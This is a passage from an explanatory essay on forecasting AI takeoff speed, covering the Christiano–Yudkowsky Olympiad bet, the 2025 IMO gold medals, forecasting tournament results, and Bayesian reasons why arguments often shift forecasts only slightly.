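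Treating Christiano's 8% as the gradual view's prediction has another problem. A commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give gold a higher chance than Yudkowsky did. If one of them expected a gradual takeoff and gave gold 20%, a gold medal would slightly favor that person's forecast over Yudkowsky's.

### The gold medals of July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet on gold. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

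Shortly before the announcement, traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave gold a 45% chance. Christiano had posted there to explain how he would settle the bet. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, and that his wish to stay consistent with his first guess had probably kept his forecast too low. He later confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market paid out.

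Whether he made his planned revision is harder to check. In November 2026 he gave a 1-in-3 chance of superintelligence within a year. That implies far shorter timelines than the 40% by 2040 he had planned, but doesn't show whether he also moved to 50% on a hard takeoff. After the market paid out, one reader admitted losing track of the models behind the disagreement, and suspected that people had conflated slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

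The medal depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* estimated only an 8% chance that the third problem would be as easy as it was. With a more typical third problem, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

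How the models won gold may be more informative than the medal itself. In 2024, a specialized Google system scored 28 points but took longer than contestants are allowed. The 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said it used general-purpose methods. Christiano had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year with a low threshold. A forecaster who gave gold a 50% chance but expected it to come from a specialized prover would have been right about the medal and still had good reason to revise their views.

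Readers disagreed about whether the headline result should change their forecasts. One wrote that it was "not an update for anyone paying attention". Another replied that it was still evidence about when gold would come and which company would get there first. The first reader had bet on gold when the market price was about 20%, so their claim was more than hindsight. They later conceded a small update because long proofs might require some ability to plan.

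### How the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts turned out

Like Christiano, many forecasters underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to win the Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned in 2022 to the AI progress that later happened.

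| What happened by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Better language models led to all four results, so the results weren't independent. The combined ratio in the experts' favor is therefore much closer to that of a single result than to the figure of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying all four ratios.

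The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Specialists may expect their own field to move fast, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that assumed no change.

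The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of existential risk, so the results gave neither side evidence that the other forecast better. But most of the questions weren't about AI, and a person's accuracy on hydrogen prices was unlikely to be closely related to their view of an intelligence explosion. Only four results were about AI, and the same technology drove all of them, so they are too few to test whether accuracy on AI questions is related to that view.

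The tournament also cannot show whether its participants changed their minds after these surprises, because they stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The follow-up study scores those forecasts without collecting new ones.

Better benchmark forecasts alone might not have changed the superforecasters' long-term views. Hadshar, working with the institute, put the participants' forecasts of training costs and algorithmic progress into a model built by the research group Epoch AI. Using the superforecasters' numbers, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, by 2070. When the organizers asked the superforecasters directly, their median forecast was 3.75%. For the tournament's experts, the figures were 65% and 16%.

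Replacing the superforecasters' inputs with Epoch AI's own, much faster ones raised the model's forecast by 23 points, to 76%. The superforecasters' disagreement with the model's structure accounted for a larger gap, about 49 points. So a superforecaster could admit to having been badly wrong about the cost of training and still think explosive growth very unlikely. These forecasts are about whether explosive growth will happen at all, which is closer to takeoff than a benchmark score is, but they don't distinguish a gradual takeoff from a sudden one.

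Some forecasters learned from repeated surprises. In forecasting contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their forecasts while superforecasters still guessed too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Alexander Wei, a student of Steinhardt's who later led OpenAI's Olympiad project, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

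The median forecast for when AI will win Olympiad gold also moved, from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later. That year included the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, but also new results in theorem proving and much faster progress on MATH than forecasters had expected. Those results bear directly on when AI will win gold, while the debate was mostly about other questions. Metaculus' output-doubling forecast moved by only about 4 percentage points around the time of the debate. Years and percentage points aren't comparable, but forecasters could clearly move the gold medal date 14 years earlier without rethinking takeoff.

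### Forecasters who explained their revisions

Ajeya Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) is a good test of the idea that results, rather than arguments, change minds. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train transformative AI, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. By August 2022 the median was about 2040, and the probability of transformative AI by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. Evidence would justify that rise in probability if it were about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. This is a larger update than Christiano planned to make if an AI won a gold medal.

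Several of Cotra's reasons for the change were arguments. AI that could automate AI research would be transformative even if it couldn't do every other job, which makes transformative AI easier to reach, and a simpler kind of training might be enough to produce it. Cotra also cited data showing that models had continued to improve as they grew and that some results had come surprisingly fast, but attributed the change more to further thought and conversations than to events.

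Yudkowsky had attacked the biological anchors report in December 2021, arguing that the brain's computing power is no guide to when AGI will arrive because AI will use computing power differently. Cotra's timelines then shortened by a decade, the direction he favored, and his critique may have prompted some of the rethinking. But its main argument didn't persuade her. She kept the framework he rejected and adjusted its inputs, and she still didn't expect a sudden jump from someone discovering a core of general intelligence.

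Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research has relied more on results. He had thought that 2025 might bring unusually fast progress as companies greatly expanded one kind of training. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he slightly lengthened his timelines because progress had been only somewhat faster than the earlier trend, with no very large jump. In April 2026, after new models proved able to complete very large programming tasks when the results were easy to check, he nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%.

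Both revisions concern timelines. Greenblatt used the lack of a jump in 2025 to judge how soon AI would automate research, though it might also seem to count against a sudden takeoff. Public releases can also understate progress. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog noted that OpenAI didn't plan to release its Olympiad model for months, so GPT-5 could be well behind what the company already had.

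Of the reasons forecasters change their forecasts, other people's views are the hardest to identify. Cotra mentioned conversations, but a conversation can either supply a new argument or just reveal that a respected colleague has shorter timelines. A forecaster who updates only on a colleague's timelines improves their all-things-considered view without learning anything new about AI. If ten forecasters revise because of each other, their published revisions may all rest on one piece of evidence.

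Forecasters may also reconstruct their reasons after the fact. They may credit a new model, which is easy to name and date, when an argument they read years earlier may be why the model impressed them. They may also give an argument too much credit. Kokotajlo suspected that events had made him receptive to the argument he credited, and a forecaster who was slow to accept the data may present a late change as the product of careful thought.

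Forecasters can avoid much of this by writing down in advance how they would revise their views, as Christiano did. The person who opened the 2023 thread *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* recommended something similar to skeptics. They argued that many people have no definite view about what a gold medal would mean, and so can see AI win one without being surprised. Others in the thread did commit to a view. One expected AI to become excellent at mathematics while remaining incompetent at most real tasks, which gave them a reason, stated two years in advance, not to be alarmed by the 2025 medals.

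### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

The record of AI progress might settle arguments about takeoff that are otherwise hard to settle. The Epoch Capabilities Index is among the best measures of this progress because Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so no single test has to cover the whole period. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI noted that this score was ahead of the trend.

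By AI Impacts' method, a five-point gain on a trend of 14 points a year is a jump of at most about four months' progress. The smallest jump the group counted was ten years, which would take a gain of 140 points at once. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also roughly tied the new record within about a week, as Christiano would expect in a crowded and well-funded field. On this measure, progress through late 2026 looks fast and smooth.

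Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that even as the world ends there might be "a bunch of smooth trendlines underneath it", but that nobody could have used them to predict the abilities that mattered. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, so the logarithm of its IQ rises in a straight line. A minor journal publishes a paper about the AI in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200.

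The Olympiad result shocked people who were watching the contest but was unremarkable to those tracking the length of tasks AI could do. Prediction markets had put the chance of gold in 2025 below 50%, and an OpenAI researcher said the result surprised many of the company's own staff. But contestants have an average of 90 minutes for each problem, and one mathematician pointed out that AI had reached tasks of about that length when METR's trend implied it would. Wei described a similar progression, in which the time top humans needed for the problems AI could solve rose tenfold at each step, from about six seconds to one minute, then 10 minutes, then 100.

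People also disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But two people may expect the same scores and disagree about how much they matter. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. New scores can show who forecasts benchmarks better, but they won't resolve a disagreement about how much high scores matter.

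The smooth index is therefore only weak evidence for a gradual takeoff. Most people who expect a jump place it later, when AI takes over its own development, so they too would mostly expect no ten-year jump by the end of 2026. If the chance of seeing none by then was 95% under a gradual takeoff and 85% under a sudden one, someone who began with a 30% probability of a sudden takeoff should lower it to about 28%. The same two years of scores could reasonably have moved that person's forecast date for AGI by several years.

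## Why arguments often move forecasts little

In most of the polls and tournaments that recorded people's views before and after an argument, forecasts changed by a few percentage points or not at all. A small revision can be the correct response to a good argument, so it isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Some people who revised their forecasts a lot may have revised them too much.

### Readers who expected a good argument

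Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and is about to read a reply to the case for gradual progress. The reader thinks the reply has a 60% chance of being convincing if takeoff will be fast and a 40% chance if it will be gradual. A convincing reply is therefore 1.5 times as likely if takeoff will be fast. If the reader does find the reply convincing, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by 1.5, from 3:7 to 4.5:7, which raises the forecast to 39%.

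Another reader also starts with a 30% chance of fast takeoff, but knows that Yudkowsky has argued skillfully since 2008 that takeoff will be fast. This reader puts the chance of a convincing reply at 88% if takeoff will be fast and 80% if it will be gradual. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so the forecast should rise only to 32%, even if the reader thinks the reply is excellent.

| Chance of a convincing reply if takeoff is fast | Chance if it is gradual | Forecast after a convincing reply | Forecast after a weak reply |
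|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| 88% | 80% | 32% | 20% |

The second reader has an 82% chance of going up to 32% and an 18% chance of going down to 20%. Weighted by those chances, the later forecasts average about 30%, the same as the present forecast. This balance is called conservation of expected evidence. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst states it as a rule that your present belief must match your best estimate of your later belief. If you expect to be at 35% on average after reading an essay, you should be at 35% already.

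A commenter on Harth's 2021 reader survey thought most people break this rule because they forget about arguments they haven't heard yet. The commenter said they predictably move toward the thesis of any book that argues for one, when they should be as likely to move away from it. The complaint is fair, but the two directions don't have to be equally likely. The rule concerns the average change, so the second reader can be 82% sure of moving toward Yudkowsky if a disappointing reply would move them much further the other way. That is roughly what happened to the reader who sided with Yudkowsky but had hoped for a stronger case.

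A forecast can drift steadily in one direction and still be consistent. A forecaster might give a 20% chance to a jump in AI ability within five years, with each year equally likely. If no jump comes, the forecast should fall each year, to 17%, 13%, 9%, 5% and finally zero. There is an 80% chance that every revision will be downward, and the small chance of a rise to 100% balances these downward revisions.

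If revisions are small because people already expect the arguments, people who know a debate well should move less than newcomers. The Harvard audience fits this, although it gave views on existential risk rather than takeoff. Kestin and Soares found that the less familiar people gave higher risk estimates than the others after the event, but not before it. This suggests that the newcomers overreacted, since merely learning what the others knew should have brought their estimates close to the others' rather than above them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. It is still possible that the newcomers were right and the experts had stopped considering new arguments.

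Readers sometimes expect particular arguments, rather than just a good one. One reader of Yudkowsky's reply found its list of examples not especially new, but had expected him to say more about recursive self-improvement, or about a core of intelligence that current systems lack. Familiar examples give a reader little reason to change their view. The absence of the other arguments could even be a small reason to move away from Yudkowsky's view, if the reader took it as a sign that he had no strong version of them.

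### The arithmetic of low and indirect forecasts

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much someone with a very low forecast can expect to change it. A person at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% probability to later being at 1% or more. If they assigned 15%, their average later forecast would be at least 0.15%, which is above their current one. By the same reasoning, they can assign at most a 0.5% probability to ever reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

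The same evidence therefore moves forecasts by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on where they start. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves one forecaster from 25% to 40%, but another from 0.1% to only 0.2%. Getting from 0.1% to 20% would take about eight independent arguments of that strength. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a good crux for a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The skeptic gives some event a 20% chance, and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The event would more than triple the skeptic's forecast, but the change would hardly show on a chart of both groups.

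The low forecast may still have been wrong. The limit applies only to what a consistent person expects, and someone who started out badly wrong is likely to be surprised. But because of the limit, a small change in percentage points is weak evidence of a closed mind. The skeptics' median of 2% for a year of 15% economic growth by 2070, which is closer to a takeoff forecast, leaves more room for change. A consistent person at 2% can give up to a 20% chance to later being at 10%.

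A study may also find little change because it asks about the risk of catastrophe when the argument was about takeoff speed. Suppose a reader thinks catastrophe is 30% likely if takeoff is fast and 20% likely if it is gradual. If they think a fast takeoff is 30% likely, their total risk is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20% = 23%. If an argument then raises their probability of a fast takeoff by 9 points, to 39%, their total risk rises by only 0.9 points, to 23.9%. To move the total by five points, an argument would have to change their probability of a fast takeoff by 50 points.

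A difference of about 10 points is realistic, since the concerned group's median risk forecast differed by nearly that much depending on whether AI suddenly became far more efficient. So an unchanged risk forecast is weak evidence that an argument about takeoff failed to persuade. This caveat doesn't apply to studies that asked about takeoff directly, such as the surveys of AI researchers.

### Views that predict the same next few years

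Arguments might also have little lasting effect because no later events confirm them. If a fast and a gradual takeoff make next year's events equally likely, those events should not change anyone's forecast of takeoff speed. For this reason, Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding anything to bet on.

Studies of AI risk support the same conclusion. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments, but their median forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. In the follow-up study, the two groups also had different cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve alignment research, while the skeptics' tended to involve lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. An answer that changed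 one group's forecasts would therefore often leave the other's unchanged.

Weak evidence adds up if it is independent. Ten independent events that are each 1.02 times as likely on the fast view would raise a reader's probability for that view from 30% to 34%, and ten at 1.1 would raise it to 53%. But ten results that share a cause, as the 2022 tournament's AI results did, count as much closer to one event than to ten.

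It is reasonable not to change one's view after events that both sides expected. It is a mistake to count those events as evidence for one's own side, for example by treating every smooth year as support for Christiano or every surprising model as support for Yudkowsky. The respondent who marked Yudkowsky down for avoiding bets had only a weak case, since Yudkowsky would find few bets to make even if he were right. For the same reason, he can't expect ordinary progress to persuade people.

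When people who disagree about takeoff speed make the same predictions, later events may not bring their views closer together. This explains why people don't converge in the years after a debate better than it explains why an essay doesn't change a reader's mind the day they read it. An essay can expose a contradiction in the reader's thinking, which they can fix without waiting for any event.

### Different background assumptions

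Belief polarization occurs when two people who disagree see the same evidence and both become more confident in their views. Many psychologists had treated it as a plain error, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) proves that consistent reasoners can do it too. In one example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white.

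If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about some other factor that affects the evidence separately from the hypothesis in dispute, such as who has the white pieces in a chess game.

Something similar could easily happen with takeoff. Suppose AI does superbly on tests while economic growth stays ordinary, and two readers agree on what each possible explanation would imply. If regulation and slow-moving firms are holding AI back, its abilities can build up without showing in the economy, so this news is more likely if takeoff will be fast (60%) than if it will be gradual (40%). If AI still lacks skills that most jobs need, developers will probably add them one at a time, so the percentages are reversed. But one reader is 90% sure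 that the obstacle is regulation and slow firms, while the other is 90% sure that it is missing skills.

| Reader's main explanation | Chance of fast takeoff before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and slow firms | 60% | 67% |
| Missing skills | 30% | 24% |

The same evidence can widen the gap between two people's forecasts, say from 30 points to 44, without either making a mistake in reasoning. This happened with Vincent and Stella, who drew opposite conclusions about risk from the same year of economic growth. Rosenberg and colleagues used the term "divergent crux" for a question whose answer should leave two people further apart on average, and their participants produced some.

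More often, background assumptions keep people's forecasts from moving much. The blog post *polarization and disagreement* points out that these assumptions may be about how reliable a source is rather than the topic itself. For example, two readers who both give a fast takeoff a 30% chance might meet a persuasive theoretical case for one. Both think that where theory is a good guide, such a case has a 90% chance of existing if takeoff will be fast and a 30% chance if it won't. Where theory is a poor guide, they think clever people will find one 60% of the time, whether or not takeoff will be fast. A reader who gives theory an 80% chance of being a good guide here should move to 50%, while one who gives it a 10% chance should move only to 32%. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, who distrusted long chains of reasoning, resemble the second reader.

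Jern and colleagues simulated thousands of pairs of consistent reasoners, using only the kinds of problem that allow their views to move apart, and between 4.8% and 11.7% of the pairs diverged. In an experiment, they also asked 417 people to diagnose an imaginary patient from two contradictory test results. In one version, a consistent reasoner should have become more confident in the first diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that both tests couldn't be right, 43% of people became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. People's background beliefs clearly affected whether they became more or less confident, but many people didn't respond as a consistent reasoner would.

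This defense covers only people who move apart in a way they couldn't have predicted. If you know before reading a debate that you will come out more convinced of your own side, you are breaking the rule about expected later beliefs, whatever your background assumptions. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization is therefore irrational under standard theory, but thinks the theory is at fault, since people can often predict which way their opinions will go and aren't always unreasonable.

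A writer who wants to change minds about takeoff speed would do better to argue about which side has the burden of proof. Another example of a sudden jump in a past technology will do little to persuade a reader who doesn't think weapons and airplanes are a guide to AI.

### Waiting for other people to move

Some readers, like one LessWrong commenter in 2019, find an argument convincing but hesitate to change their views because people they respect haven't changed theirs.

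In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) discuss Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs can't disagree if they all know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone knows them. They don't expect full discussion to end every dispute, because real people start from different beliefs and can't easily verify each other's honest estimates. But a person who disagrees with an equally informed colleague should still allow for the chance of being the one who is wrong.

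Forecasters who defer to each other change their forecasts only a little at first. Suppose ten forecasters all start at 30%, and each gives 25% weight to their own reasoning and 75% to the group's latest average. They all read an essay that would move them to 50% if they relied only on their own reasoning. Their first new forecasts are only 35%. Once they see each other's numbers, they move to 39%, then 42%, and after ten rounds they are at 49%. If the essay convinces only one of the ten, that person ends up at about 36% and the group's average settles at 32%.

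So if forecasters defer to each other, an argument should change their views slowly at first, then more if many of them privately agree with it. A study that ends after the first round would record a quarter of the eventual effect. Deference could also make views change too much. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) note in *Small steps to accuracy* that a group can overreact when people copy each other, even if no individual overreacts to the evidence they see.

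Whether it is reasonable to hold back until peers move depends on how those peers reached their views. Ten people who studied takeoff separately deserve much more weight than ten who read the same essay in 2018. The participants in the adversarial collaboration who expected to move when their peers did may have had good reason to, but Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't rule out social pressure. This would be easier to judge if forecasters published the forecast they would make from their own reasoning alone next to their all-things-considered forecast. Otherwise a group can stay at 35% because every member is waiting for the others to move.

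### Defending earlier forecasts

All the explanations so far can make a small revision sensible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a coauthor of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, found good evidence for a less flattering explanation. For nearly 20 years he collected forecasts of political and economic events from experts, most of whom had doctorates. His 2005 book on the results divides the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones.

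Tetlock used experts' own earlier probabilities to calculate how far a surprising result should move them. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. At those rates, a fox who should have moved from 30% to 50% would stop at about 42%, and a hedgehog at about 34%. Differences in background assumptions can't explain the shortfall, because the experts had supplied the assumptions themselves.

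The experts defended their failed forecasts by saying that they had nearly been right, that they had made the safer mistake, or that the long-term trend would still prove them correct. Almost none of them said that a rival had nearly been right. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, which leaves a person with nothing to revise. Most estimated probabilities without allowing for the chance that a rival's view of the world was correct instead of their own. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines such "belief-system defenses" and how well they serve experts who get things wrong.

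The defense that a predicted event just hasn't happened yet is especially easy to use about takeoff. Someone who expects a jump in the 2030s can fairly say in 2026 that it isn't due yet, but someone who expected it by 2025 and never stated a date would be making an excuse. Christiano's Olympiad forecast is a milder case, since he admitted that he had probably been too keen to stay consistent. But Tetlock's experts were reacting to events, and nobody has measured whether people who argue about takeoff under-update as much after reading a good essay.

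One remedy is for forecasters to specify in advance how much a given outcome should change their forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that rival schools of thought negotiate "reputational bets" and that scorecards reward those who honor them. Christiano's plan for revising his takeoff forecast after an Olympiad gold medal was only part of such a bet, because nobody was responsible for checking whether he followed it.

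Imagining a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely, and open-minded people are especially prone to this. Tetlock asked some experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities for the Canadian question should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and it was 2.09 among the foxes, the more open-minded experts. Adjusting the totals back to 1 left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A reader who barely changes their forecast after reading a vivid scenario of an intelligence explosion may be stubborn, or may be sensibly allowing for this effect.

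### Are small revisions a sign of skill?

Good forecasters tend to revise in small steps. Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 people in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament and scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). People who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent ones. The typical participant revised once per question, by about 20 percentage points, while superforecasters revised about four times, by 11 points each time.

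Forecasters who made small revisions were accurate mainly because their first forecasts were already good, so their accuracy is not a reason for others to revise less. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if everyone had made smaller revisions, accuracy fell by up to 4%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions and only 25% with smaller ones, although the gain from larger ones was tiny. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

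Half of these questions closed within 81 days, so participants could find out how good their first forecasts were. For takeoff, there is no record yet that separates good first forecasts from poor ones, and a small revision to a poor forecast makes only a small part of the correction needed. The researchers also caution that their results may not carry over to fields where sudden large changes are common, and people disagree about whether AI is one of those fields.

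In their data, how often people revised their forecasts may be the better guide to accuracy. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but became more accurate as a question went on. By that standard, the long stability of the Metaculus forecast on output doubling doesn't suggest that its forecasters were careful.

### The case that arguments work slowly

All of this assumes that any effect an argument has will soon appear in its readers' forecasts. Defenders of argument can reply that an argument may first change which questions people ask. Christiano's output-doubling test became a Metaculus question. AI Impacts' dispute with people who expected a jump led it to collect the historical data that later shifted Grace's view. AI researchers have been giving probabilities for an intelligence explosion in surveys since 2016 because somebody thought the argument was worth including.

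An argument can also change how a reader will respond to later evidence without changing their current forecast. Suppose a reader gives fast takeoff a 30% chance and has never thought about AI speeding up AI research. An essay persuades them that the chance of measuring a large speedup is 45% if takeoff will be fast and 15% if it will be gradual. Until someone takes that measurement, their forecast stays at 30%, and a survey would find no effect. If someone then measures a large speedup, the forecast rises to 56%, and the reader will probably credit the measurement rather than the essay. Researchers could detect this effect by asking people, before and after they read an essay, how they would react to particular findings. The adversarial collaboration asked for conditional forecasts of this kind, but used them to find cruxes rather than to test individual arguments.

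Arguments can also change a field's average forecast slowly, through newcomers. Imagine a field whose members give a fast takeoff a 20% chance on average, while people entering it, who learned a newer argument early on, give it 45%. If a tenth of the field is replaced each year, the average will rise to about 30% in five years without anyone changing their mind. A panel that follows only the original members would miss this change, and an eight-week study would be too short to detect it.

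This is a good reason not to treat the short studies as conclusive, but the longer records give it only modest support. Two people had the impression that LessWrong moved toward gradual takeoff in the three years after Christiano's essay. The surveys of AI researchers are a better test because each one draws a new sample, which includes newcomers to the field. Their median answers about the two years after human-level AI were the same in 2023 as in 2016. If published arguments were slowly shifting the field in either direction, the change was not yet visible after seven years.
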